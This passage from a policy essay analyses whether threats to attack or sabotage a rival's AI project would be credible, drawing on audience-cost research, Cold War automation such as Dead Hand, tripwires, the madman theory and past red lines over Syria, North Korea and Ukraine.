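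People who want AI to slow down may not support bombing China to achieve it. Polls about fighting China mostly concern Taiwan, and their results differ widely. The Reagan Institute's 2025 defence survey found that 60% of Americans would commit US forces if China invaded, while the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found in 2024 that little more than a third would send troops. Even the 60% figure concerns an invasion, which is much easier to understand than an advance in machine learning.

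No known published poll has measured American support for attacking a Chinese data centre, or how Americans would judge a president who threatened an attack and didn't carry it out. The closest recent comparison is the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, which President Trump had warned might happen. A CNN poll taken afterwards found that 56% of Americans disapproved and 44% approved. Most Americans also opposed attacking Syria in 2013, although President Obama had publicly drawn a red line there. Unlike China, neither Iran nor Syria could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

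If bombing is unpopular, the popularity a leader would lose by attacking has to be weighed against the audience cost of backing down. Suppose the sceptical leader would lose 5 in popularity by attacking, in addition to being 6 worse off for other reasons. An audience cost of 8 is then no longer enough to make him attack, because it would have to be above 11.

A president could also back down more easily because voters could not see whether China had begun an intelligence recursion, the red line that Hendrycks proposes. They would hear about classified assessments secondhand, and AI companies and academics would disagree about whether humans still directed the research. The president could say that his analysts had revised their estimate, the kind of excuse that worked in Levendusky and Horowitz's study. Gartzke and Lupu doubt that the public knows enough even about ordinary crises for audience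 cost theory to work.

An opposition senator could contradict the president by citing a leaked intelligence report, or the head of an American AI company could testify that China had crossed the line. Their criticism would hurt him most if voters already wanted to attack, but then he would be in trouble even if he had made no promise. For instance, if a Chinese AI system had visibly caused a disaster, the disaster would probably put more pressure on him to act than anything he had said beforehand.

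The American president could try to make it even harder for himself to back down by choosing a trigger that anyone can check, such as a date by which China must admit inspectors to a named data centre. Everyone could then see whether China had complied, but people in China would also see if Xi gave in. A missed deadline might also lead the United States to attack before the project was dangerous.

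### Secret attacks and private threats

Leaders seem more likely to order sabotage than any other kind of attack, but audience costs do little to make a threat of secret sabotage credible. If a president tells only Beijing that American hackers will disrupt a training run and then calls them off, voters can't punish him for backing down because they never knew about the threat.

A private threat can still be informative. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), Trager describes Germany conveying its position to Russia through diplomats, in noncommittal language and without risking its standing with a domestic audience. Trager's *Long Term Consequences of Aggressive Diplomacy* (2012) studies the aftermath of Austria's threats against Russia during the Crimean War. A threatened state may change its alliances or look for ways to drain the threatener's resources, so a government has reason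 not to make even private threats lightly. This source of credibility is probably weaker between Washington and Beijing, which already treat each other as rivals and so have less goodwill to lose.

Covert action can also be a signal if the rival detects it. Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in 2017 that intelligence services often discover each other's secret operations and can learn from them. An operation costs money, may provoke retaliation, and could embarrass the leader at home if it became public. A government that accepts that expense and those risks shows that it cares about the outcome. If Chinese engineers found American malware in a data centre's control system, Beijing would have better evidence of American intentions than a speech could provide. But the malware would be much stronger evidence that the United States was willing to commit sabotage than that it was willing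 to launch missiles.

The two governments might even prefer to keep such a discovery to themselves. Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft in the Korean War. American officials knew but said nothing publicly, partly because they feared that voters would demand a wider war. Moscow showed Washington that it was willing to fight for its allies, and neither government had to answer to an angry public.

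A president who publicly threatens to stop a Chinese AI project, then has hackers cripple it in secret, may incur an audience cost even though he kept his word, because voters see no action and think he backed down. He can avoid this by leaking the operation or by choosing an attack that everyone can see, the most visible being a missile strike. A leak would give up deniability and put Chinese leaders under public pressure to retaliate.

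## Automatic responses and the appearance of irrationality

A leader who has publicly threatened an AI project can still decide, when the moment comes, that making an excuse is better than going to war. To make the threat more credible, he could give the decision to a person or machine that won't reconsider it, or persuade the rival that he doesn't weigh consequences as other people do. History News Network quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, a former student of Schelling's, who argues that retaliating after your country has been wiped out is pointless, so the best deterrent might be a doomsday machine or a partly crazy leader.

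### Authority given in advance

In the 1950s a Soviet attack might have cut President Eisenhower off from his forces before he could order retaliation. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how Eisenhower authorised a few senior commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him first. The authority applied after a nuclear attack on the United States or a major assault on large American forces abroad, and it lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president. If the Warsaw Pact had overrun American troops in West Germany with ordinary tanks, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war.

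Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording so that nobody would assume this authority by accident. One set of orders, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, refers to a procedure for confirming that a nuclear attack had happened, and requires the commander to warn bomber crews that he might recall them. But delegated authority can spread. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, passed it on to officers below him because he regularly lost contact with Washington.

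Eisenhower kept his delegation of authority to approve nuclear strikes secret, so it could not make his threats more believable. Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The public learned of the instructions in the early 1980s. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson apparently kept them in force.

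The Soviet Union later built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe how it worked:

1. Once someone had switched it on, sensors watched for the radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
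3. If it had none, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

Under Perimeter, the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, a person still made the final decision to launch. Moscow kept the system secret, and the American analyst Bruce Blair described it publicly only in 1993. Former Soviet officials later told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that the system was partly meant to calm their own leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch on a doubtful warning if they knew retaliation was assured.

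The Soviet Union's Perimeter system would have acted only after a nuclear attack, when the country had little left to lose. An automatic attack on an AI project would start a conflict between two intact countries, so a leader would have much more reason to keep control of the decision.

### Tripwires

A government can also place soldiers where an enemy would have to kill them to attack. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling asked what the 7,000 American troops in West Berlin could do against the Soviet army. He answered that "they can die", and that no president could then stay out of the war.

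In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast doubt that small forces bind a government in this way. The United States withdrew its peacekeepers after suffering casualties in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, without a public backlash. In October 1941, German submarines attacked two American destroyers, killing 126 Americans, but President Roosevelt did not order retaliation.

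The surveys they review have mixed results. Tomz found that the penalty for backing down was larger once 20 Americans had died. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested scenarios with troops stationed abroad and found effects that were small, absent, or limited to certain situations.

Soviet and East German archives also contain no sign of a plan to invade West Berlin, so Reiter and Poast conclude that the garrison had no attack to deter. This evidence isn't quite decisive, since Soviet leaders might have ignored the option because the troops were there. Korea is better evidence for their view. North Korea held back in 1949, when a substantial American force was in the South, and attacked in 1950, when only a small one remained.

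*Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, takes the opposite view, arguing that nationalism makes it hard for a government to abandon even a small force. Gartzke and Kagotani (2017), in *Being There*, found that deterrence worked better for American allies when more of America's military strength was on their territory, and worse when more of it was merely nearby. But they measured the share of American forces, so larger deployments may deter because they can fight.

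Tripwire forces don't help a state that wants to stop an AI project inside its rival's borders, because it has no soldiers there to put in the way, but they could help the target deter an attack. An American garrison beside a data centre in the Emirates would give an attacker another risk to consider, though Reiter and Poast's argument implies that air defences would deter better than a few hundred soldiers.

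They also warn that an attacker may strike despite a tripwire if it can win before reinforcements arrive, because it will then hold a stronger position. An AI developer could similarly cross a red line quickly and copy its model to many sites before the threatener reacted.

### Whether people believe an automated threat

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. Everyone first read a vague warning and then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon, with either Putin or an AI system in control of the launch.

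In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the vague warning, and 56% thought so after an explicit threat. Automating the threat raised the average estimated chance of nuclear use by another 12 percentage points. About 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the one Putin controlled.

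Participants in the first experiment were told outright that a computer would make the final decision, but the roughly 1,060 participants in the second were not. The second group still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

In the third experiment, 117 members of parliament read all three versions.

| Threat | Estimated chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon | Opposition to defying Putin, on a 7-point scale | Estimated chance of accidental use |
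| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague | 34.3% | 2.5 | Not reported |
| Explicit, Putin in control | 38.5% | 2.8 | 26.3% |
| Explicit, automated | 39.1% | 3.0 | 28.2% |

The MPs found the automated threat hardly more believable than the one Putin controlled. Even so, they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

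Most of the gain in credibility among the MPs came from making the threat explicit, which requires no machine. Explicit threats also had a drawback, because they increased public support for higher British military spending. Participants read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on, whereas a real threatener would have to prove this to a suspicious rival.

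### Standing orders and hidden access

An automatic missile strike on an AI project is hard to imagine, but governments already give commanders standing permission for some cyberattacks. In 2018 President Trump signed a classified order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, that made it easier for the military to approve offensive cyber operations without a long review by other agencies. Congress also authorised the military to act in foreign networks against continuing cyber campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The Biden administration reportedly revised the order in 2022 to give the White House more oversight.

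The congressional authority concerns attacks on the United States, so it would not obviously cover a Chinese training run. A president could issue a separate order authorizing a general to attack one, but that would only move the decision to the general. The general might worry less than the president about starting a war, which would make an attack somewhat more likely. The president could also cancel the order at any time, and Beijing would not know its terms.

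Fully automatic retaliation may be closer to reality in cyber operations than anywhere else. Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, told *Wired* in 2014 that the National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind, which would detect an incoming cyberattack and retaliate without human involvement. He objected that attackers often route their traffic through other countries, so the program might strike the wrong country.

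States also break into a rival's networks long before they intend to do damage. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that the United States had placed malware in Russia's power grid, partly as a warning. In 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had hidden in American infrastructure, in some cases for at least five years, so that it could cause disruption in a crisis. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Chinese officials later hinted at a private meeting in Geneva that these intrusions were connected with American support for Taiwan, and the Americans present took this as a warning.

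Malware already planted in a rival's systems makes a threat of sabotage more believable because a leader could carry it out quickly. It doesn't commit him to attacking, though, since he can leave the malware unused without penalty. To commit himself, he would need something like a program that spoils a training run unless it receives a daily message telling it not to. But a broken connection could set off the program, and a target that knew about it would search for it.

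### What an automatic attack would need

An automatic response can deter only if it has a clear trigger and a reliable sensor, and the rival knows about it. Perimeter had the first two. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and it produces radiation, tremors and a pressure wave, so readings from different instruments can confirm one another.

AI progress provides no such event if, as MIRI argues, an intelligence recursion happens gradually. The threatener could instead set a limit on something easier to measure, such as a data centre's electricity use. But a huge data centre might only be serving customers, while the dangerous research ran on smaller machines elsewhere. A developer that knew the limit could also stay just below it.

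Suitable sensors are also hard to find. Satellites can photograph buildings and detect waste heat, but they can't show what the chips are computing. Spies and intercepted messages might reveal more, but someone has to interpret that information, and the developer can plant false evidence. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American nuclear attack, but officials gave it mostly information that supported their existing fears. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the program's bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviets raised the readiness of their nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. A program for judging China's AI progress could have the same fault if worried analysts chose its data.

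Finally, the threatener would have to tell the rival about the system and show that nobody could switch it off. Showing this seems hard, because engineers can rewrite a program the day after a demonstration, and explaining how the sensors work would help the rival fool them. If the threatener kept an override in case of mistakes, the rival could hope that a frightened president would use it.

Mistakes would probably be common. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 large AI projects have crossed the line, and that a system detects 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would give 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. In the earlier table, the convinced leader gained 35 by striking and lost 12. If he gains the 35 only when the alarm is correct but loses the 12 every time, his average gain per alarm is about 9.4, which is less than his loss. An automatic system would therefore attack in cases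 where the leader would hold back if he still had the choice.

Human judgement has stopped false alarms from escalating. In November 1979 American computers showed 2,200 incoming Soviet missiles. The Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) recounts that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about a minute from calling President Carter to recommend retaliation when he learned that the warning was false. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a computer error.

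Officials have also objected that an instant response may hit targets that no longer matter. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, advised dropping the option of launching missiles while under attack. The National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019) reports his complaint that the American missiles would strike "empty Soviet silos". An automatic strike on a data centre might likewise come after the developer had moved its best model elsewhere.

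The usual argument for automation, that leaders may have too little time to decide, is also weak here. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American version of Dead Hand in 2019 because new weapons leave leaders so little time to respond to a nuclear attack. An AI project takes months or years, so a president would have time to consult his advisers. His only reason to automate the attack would be to bind himself, and his advisers would probably tell him not to.

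### The uses of madness

A leader who can't make his response automatic might still convince the rival that he will act irrationally. In his March 1959 lecture "The Political Uses of Madness", Daniel Ellsberg argued that a blackmailer only needs his victim to think it likely enough that he will carry out his threat. A reputation for recklessness can therefore make a threat credible even if no sensible person would carry it out.

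Suppose the target gains 50 if it finishes its AI project and loses 100 if the threatener attacks. If it thinks the chance of an attack is p, continuing is worth 50 × (1 − p) − 100 × p, which is negative when p is above one third. The target might put the chance at 5% if the threatener's president seemed cautious, and continue, but at 40% if the president seemed unstable, and stop.

Schelling similarly argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a person who can't understand the consequences of his actions, or seems not to care about them, is hard to threaten, so being obviously rational can be a disadvantage.

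### Nixon's alert

Richard Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he might do anything to end the war, and he called this the "Madman Theory", according to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman.

In October 1969, after shelving plans for a major attack on North Vietnam, Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert. For over two weeks the military kept more bombers ready and changed its usual flights and communications. Towards the end, nuclear-armed B-52s patrolled over northern Alaska. The alert was meant to be visible to Soviet intelligence but not to the American public. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, interpret it as a signal to Moscow and Hanoi that Nixon would do whatever was necessary to end the war.

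The military didn't carry out the plan as Nixon intended. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* describes commanders resisting some orders, following others only in part, and putting extra energy into the ones that suited them. FAS notes that not even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff knew the alert's purpose, and that State Department historians with full access to the classified files could not give a definitive account of it.

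Moscow eventually noticed the alert, but Seitz and Talmadge (2025) write in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* that the Soviets could not work out what Nixon wanted. Some evidence suggests they thought he was warning them not to attack China. That was a reasonable guess, because China put its own nuclear forces on full alert the same month. Nixon's alert did not end the Vietnam War on American terms.

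A leader who secretly raised his forces' readiness over an AI project could also be misunderstood. Chinese officials who noticed unusual bomber flights would probably think first of Taiwan, and they could not tell from the flights that they were meant to stop a training run.

### Leaders with a reputation for madness

McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, tested the theory statistically, using news reports to measure how often people described each leader as mad. Such reputations are rare. An analysis of leaders from 1986 to 2010, described in Good Authority's *Perhaps Putin thinks acting crazy is a good strategy*, found that the press had accused fewer than 8% of them of insanity even once, and fewer than 2% regularly.

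McManus later corrected an error in her data on military strength. In the revised results, other states are more likely to start a military dispute with a leader who has a strong reputation for madness (coefficient 0.902, standard error 0.140). For a pair of leaders otherwise at the sample's average risk of 0.7%, such a reputation implies a risk of about 6%.

Seeming mad also doesn't appear to help a leader who starts a dispute. The target responds with a military threat or action in 42% of all disputes, and a strong reputation for madness raises the chance from that average to about 59%, though this estimate depends on only about 14 disputes. A slight reputation for madness, however, makes such a response less likely when the leader's country has less than about 40% of the two countries' combined military strength.

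Leaders may gain a reputation for madness because they are already in trouble with other countries. McManus tries to account for this by using each leader's reputation from the year before and controlling for recent disputes. Saddam Hussein also has a large influence on the results, and he is a poor model for an American or Chinese leader. Still, the results do not support the idea that a superpower would deter more effectively by appearing insane. Seeming slightly mad benefits weaker states, and neither the United States nor China is clearly weak compared with the other.

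Experiments provide slightly more support for the madman theory. Schwartz's *Madman or Mad Genius* reports five survey experiments in which perceived madness gave a leader limited advantages against foreign opponents but hurt the leader significantly at home. That domestic damage could weaken the threat. If Chinese officials saw voters and members of Congress turning against an erratic president, they might expect others in Washington to restrain him.

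### Trump's unpredictability

Donald Trump has claimed that unpredictability works. *Four Types of Madness* (2019), a manuscript by McManus, notes that he took credit for getting North Korea to negotiate with an approach others had called "crazy". North Korea did negotiate, but it kept its nuclear weapons. In April 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described Trump's changing tariff demands as "strategic uncertainty".

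Seitz and Talmadge think Trump's tariffs show why appearing irrational rarely works. He retreated from his most extreme tariffs after markets fell in April 2025, which showed that he does care about costs. Some on Wall Street reportedly nicknamed this TACO, for "Trump Always Chickens Out". Canada also struggled to know what to concede, because Trump complained at different times about its defence spending, fentanyl smuggling and trade practices. Britain did make concessions, but Seitz and Talmadge attribute such successes mainly to American economic power. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* also predicts that the approach will fail.

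Trump's behavior on trade is an imperfect guide to whether he would carry out military threats, and he has since attacked Iran a second time. Chinese leaders might conclude that he is willing to use force when he doesn't expect serious consequences. That would make a threat against a weaker country believable, but it would give China less reason to fear that he would accept a nuclear war over an AI project.

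### Sparing a rival that gives way

It is hard to convince a target that it will be safe if it complies, whether the threat comes from a machine or an erratic leader. Suppose again that the target sees a 40% chance of attack if it continues, so that continuing is worth −10. If it sees a 10% chance that an unstable president will attack even if it stops, stopping is also worth −10, and it has no reason to stop. The economist Sandeep Baliga makes this point in Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security?*, saying that a useful madman must be accommodating when the other side does what he wants.

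An automatic system could attack a developer that obeys the threatener, because it can raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags a harmless project in 5% of checks, and the errors are independent, an obedient developer faces a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks. Obeying would still be safer than disobeying if the system nearly always caught violators, but the developer would also have a strong reason to harden its data centres or disable the sensors.

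McManus suggests a way for a leader to seem mad without this drawback. *Four Types of Madness* distinguishes leaders who seem unable to reason from leaders who reason normally but have extreme preferences. It also distinguishes extremism about everything from extremism about one issue. She thinks extreme preferences on a single issue help most in bargaining. A president who seemed ready to risk almost anything to stop superintelligence, but was otherwise predictable and kept his agreements, could be both frightening and trustworthy. He would need to have held that view consistently for years, because a conviction that first appeared during a crisis would look like a bluff.

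## Red lines that were not enforced, and reputation

A rival that doubts a threat can look at whether the threatener carried out earlier ones. American presidents and Vladimir Putin have announced red lines and then let others cross them. Political scientists disagree about whether this makes later threats less believable.

### Syria

On 20 August 2012 a reporter asked President Obama whether he might use the military to secure Syria's chemical weapons. He said that seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" was a red line and would change his calculus (White House, 2012). He promised "enormous consequences" but did not say what they would be, or how many weapons would have to be moved or used to trigger them.

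Harvey and Mitton (2015), in *Fighting for Credibility*, count 11 Syrian chemical attacks that the United States did not respond to. In April 2013, after American intelligence agencies reported signs of sarin, a nerve agent, Obama said that proof would make him "rethink the range of options". The Los Angeles Times' *Obama’s ‘red line’ on Syria grows softer* (2013) describes him as far from embracing military action. Other officials sounded firmer, and Farley (2013), in *Obama’s Blurry Red Line*, quotes one saying that the president "means what he says".

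On 21 August 2013 Syrian forces killed about 1,400 people with sarin in the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. Obama prepared missile strikes, but on 30 August he decided to hold back and ask Congress for permission instead. Brookings' *The end of the U.S.-dominated order in the Middle East* notes that most of his closest foreign-policy advisers had warned him about American credibility. "I didn't set a red line," he told reporters on 4 September. "The world set a red line." A Senate committee approved an operation of up to 90 days, but public opinion was against him, and the full Congress never voted.

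Secretary of State John Kerry then remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons within a week. Russia took up the idea, and Syria agreed to join the treaty banning such weapons and let inspectors oversee the destruction of its declared stockpile, about 1,300 tonnes. In the White House's *Weekly Address* (2013), Obama partly credited the threat of force. Harvey and Mitton agree, and call the outcome a clear victory for coercive diplomacy. The threat failed to deter the attack, but it probably helped compel Syria to give up far more of its weapons than a few days of bombing could have destroyed.

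Syria did not give up all its chemical weapons. On 4 April 2017 its aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people, and three days later President Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. Syrian forces kept using chlorine. After a chlorine attack killed about 40 people at Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites linked to chemical weapons. The next year the United States accused Syria of another chlorine attack but did not strike.

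International investigators are not known to have blamed Syria for any sarin attack that took place after the first American strike. Assad may have learned from enforcement which weapon he could get away with using. A developer might likewise learn from a limited attack on one AI project which kinds of research the threatener would tolerate.

### North Korea

In November 1993 President Clinton said that North Korea "cannot be allowed to develop a nuclear bomb". The following spring North Korea removed fuel containing enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs from its Yongbyon reactor. Defence Secretary William Perry had the military plan a strike on the site with cruise missiles and stealth aircraft. He expected the strike to succeed but thought it might well start a war. Commanders estimated the war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first 90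 days.

Perry preferred sanctions, with reinforcements in case North Korea reacted violently. Clinton's team was discussing this plan on 16 June when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung would freeze his programme. Under an agreement signed that October, North Korea stopped producing plutonium for about eight years.

After the agreement collapsed, President George W. Bush said in 2003 that the United States would not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea. In October 2006, the American negotiator Christopher Hill said that the country could have a future or nuclear weapons, but not both. North Korea tested its first bomb days later. Bush responded with UN sanctions and drew a different line, saying that he would hold North Korea "fully accountable" if it passed nuclear weapons or material to anyone else.

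By the following summer American officials knew that North Korea had helped Syria build the reactor that Israel then bombed. Bush did not punish North Korea for this, and in 2008 he took it off the American list of state sponsors of terrorism to keep disarmament talks going. In January 2017 Donald Trump wrote "It won't happen!" about a North Korean missile that could reach the United States. North Korea tested an intercontinental missile that July.

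None of these retreats seems to have persuaded North Korea that the United States would abandon South Korea, and North Korea has not invaded. Each time, the United States held back for the same reason, which was that North Korea could shell Seoul. An American president facing a Chinese AI project would have a similar but much stronger reason to hold back, and could just as easily replace a crossed red line with a new one further on.

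### Russia and Western weapons for Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences greater than any in their history. Three days later he ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto higher alert. In September 2022 the foreign ministry said that the United States would cross a red line and become a party to the war if it supplied Ukraine with longer-range missiles. In 2023 Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that Russia would regard F-16 fighters in Ukraine as a nuclear threat.

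Western governments sent Ukraine rocket artillery, then tanks, longer-range missiles and F-16s. In September 2024 Putin said that NATO countries would be at war with Russia if they let Ukraine fire such missiles deep into Russia. President Biden gave permission in November. Russia loosened its published conditions for using nuclear weapons and fired a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, but it did not attack the countries that had supplied the weapons.

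Russia's warnings did not stop the arms deliveries but probably slowed them. Biden refused for more than a year to send the longer-range missiles, partly because he feared a wider war. The warnings may also have helped deter NATO from sending troops to fight, which Russia feared more and which NATO did not do.

Western governments moved in steps, none of which seemed worth a nuclear war. MIRI calls this tactic "salami slicing", and it has doubts about a red line at automated AI research partly because a rival could use the same tactic there. A Chinese or American threat might then delay a rival's project without stopping it.

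### Whether rivals remember

Daryl Press argues that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. In *What causes credibility?*, he used American and British archives to study the crises over Berlin and Cuba from 1958 to 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and backed down, but Western officials found its threats increasingly credible. In *The Credibility of Power*, Press (2004) reached a similar conclusion about Nazi Germany, whose leaders believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it didn't.

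Jonathan Mercer reached his own sceptical conclusion by studying crises before the First World War and around the Korean War. *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel, 2013) quotes Mercer's example of Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state in 1950, who was certain that his country's credibility was at stake in Korea. Mercer found that leaders often worry about this needlessly. In his theory, a government attributes a rival's retreat to circumstances and its firmness to character, so states can get a reputation for resolve but not for weakness.

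In the main statistical reply, *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used records of 2,332 military disputes from 1816 to 2001 to test whether a state that had backed down without fighting was more likely to face a new challenge. They gave a retreat full weight the year after it happened and a tenth less each year after that. They controlled for military strength, distance, alliances, democracy and how many disputes the state had recently been in.

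| Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Backed down last year, against no retreat in ten years | More than twice as likely to face a challenge |
| The same, counting only challengers that were not party to the retreat | About 60% more likely |
| Backed down over territory, and the new dispute is also about territory | More than 15 times as likely |
| No military victory in ten years, against a victory last year | 50% more likely |

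States that back down may have some weakness that also invites the next challenge. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo partly address this by comparing each pair of countries only with itself over time, and they still find an effect of backing down. This rules out lasting differences between countries as the explanation, but not a temporary weakness such as political turmoil at home. Their figure for victories is less secure, because the effect of a victory disappears if they don't control for how many disputes a state has been in.

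They also explain why Press might have missed the effect. By the time a crisis begins, officials have already used a rival's past behaviour to judge its interests, so they discuss those interests without mentioning the past. Argentina's leaders thought Britain would not fight for the Falklands in 1982 partly because it had given way over other colonial issues, such as Rhodesia. They discussed this before the invasion, and a historian who read only later records would find little sign of it.

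Another weakness of Press's Soviet case is that Western officials may have taken Soviet threats more seriously because Soviet nuclear forces were growing, and might have taken them more seriously still if Khrushchev had bluffed less often. Harvey and Mitton add that the theory Press and Mercer refute, in which only past behaviour matters, is crude and that no prominent deterrence theorist holds it. On balance, a retreat probably does invite challenges, though mostly over similar issues and less from states that were not involved.

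### Syria and Crimea

Russia seized Crimea about six months after Obama called off his strike. *America's Reputation*, a post on a Columbia University blog, quotes the columnist Marc Thiessen's claim that Putin expected to face no consequences in Ukraine because Assad had faced none in Syria. Brookings' *President Obama's message to Assad, Putin, and Khamenei* claims only that Obama's conduct must have made Putin's decision easier.

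The journalist Julia Ioffe asked officials and experts in Moscow whether Russia's actions in Ukraine were connected to the unenforced red line in Syria. The American Conservative's *Syria Hawks Were Completely Wrong About the ‘Red Line’ and Ukraine* quotes a foreign ministry source who said that the two were not connected "in any way" and a well-connected editor who called the link "absolutely made up". This isn't strong evidence, because Russian officials would be unlikely to admit that an American show of force could have stopped them, and very few people knew Putin's reasoning.

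But there are other reasons to doubt the claim. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) describes the seizure of Crimea as a short-term, tactical decision that Putin made after the fall of Ukraine's government took him by surprise. Obama pointed out that Putin had invaded Georgia in 2008, while Bush was president and more than 100,000 American troops were in Iraq. The Atlantic Council replies that Putin may have felt free to attack Georgia because those troops were tied down, but this is an argument about American power rather than reputation.

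Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results don't give the claim much support either. They found that retreats in disputes about other matters had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on later territorial challenges. The United States also had no treaty obligation to fight for Ukraine. Syria might have made Putin a little more confident, but he had good reason to expect American troops to stay out whatever Obama had done there.

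### What China could learn from Iran

The American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites would make a threat against Chinese AI more believable only if the reputation they earned the United States applied to a very different target. A critic of Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, writing in War on the Rocks, rejects the idea that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another.

The issue in Iran was at least similar, since the attacks were meant to keep a rival from acquiring a dangerous technology. They could persuade Chinese leaders that an American president would treat such a technology as a reason for war. But Chinese leaders would also consider how presidents treat rivals that have nuclear weapons. Their best evidence is that the United States has not attacked North Korea since its first nuclear test and has kept its own troops out of Ukraine. The attacks on Iran therefore probably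 make American sabotage of a Chinese AI project somewhat more credible, and a missile strike only slightly more credible.

Who makes the threat also matters. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a retreat was about as likely to invite challenges whether or not the leader responsible was still in office, which suggests that reputations belong to states. But the political scientist Danielle Lupton argues in *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) that leaders acquire their own reputations, especially through what they say and do early in office. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* reports growing agreement that both states and leaders have reputations. If so, Trump's successor would inherit only part of whatever credibility Trump gained by attacking Iran.

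That study also argues that leaders can earn a reputation abroad through decisions at home. After President Reagan fired striking air traffic controllers in 1981, Soviet officials reportedly told American visitors they were impressed. A president who shut down a dangerous project at an American AI company, at real economic cost, might similarly convince Beijing that he took the danger seriously.

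### The first AI red line

Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have declared a red line for the other's AI, so neither has a record of enforcing one. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's alternative index of reputation shows why the first test of such a red line could matter so much. The index subtracts a state's recent victories from its recent retreats and divides by all its recent disputes, giving less weight to older disputes. A state whose only dispute ended in retreat scores 1, the worst possible score. With nine other disputes in the same year, none ending in retreat or victory, it would score 0.1.

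A government's first response would also be valuable evidence about its interests, because it is unusually hard for outsiders to tell how much a government fears a rival's superintelligence. Rivals would therefore learn from that response even if, as Press might answer, they still looked at power and interests.

The dispute over how to word a red line is partly about this risk. Hendrycks and Khoja defend some deliberate ambiguity. They point out that no rival has taken down the American power grid, although the United States has not said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. Laws also use deliberately loose words such as "reasonable", and people still obey them. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" would be too vague a trigger, and they want governments to start with a loosely defined line and clarify it through regular talks. If talks fail,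 a state can use a small early attack to show the rival that it has crossed the line.

The comparison with law seems weak because a court decides what "reasonable" means and both parties have to accept its ruling, but Washington and Beijing have no such court. Rivals may also have not attacked the power grid for other reasons, such as having nothing to gain from a blackout in peacetime.

MIRI wants clear lines that outsiders can monitor, drawn much earlier, for instance at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. It argues that a line at fully automated AI research leaves too little time to respond, and that even developers can't predict what a new model will be able to do or how much they can improve it after training. Factories and large data centres are much easier to see. MIRI admits that stopping AI development so early would delay some of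 its benefits. Leaders might also be less willing to go to war over a chip factory than over a system about to give their rival permanent dominance, so they could be less likely to enforce the clearer line.

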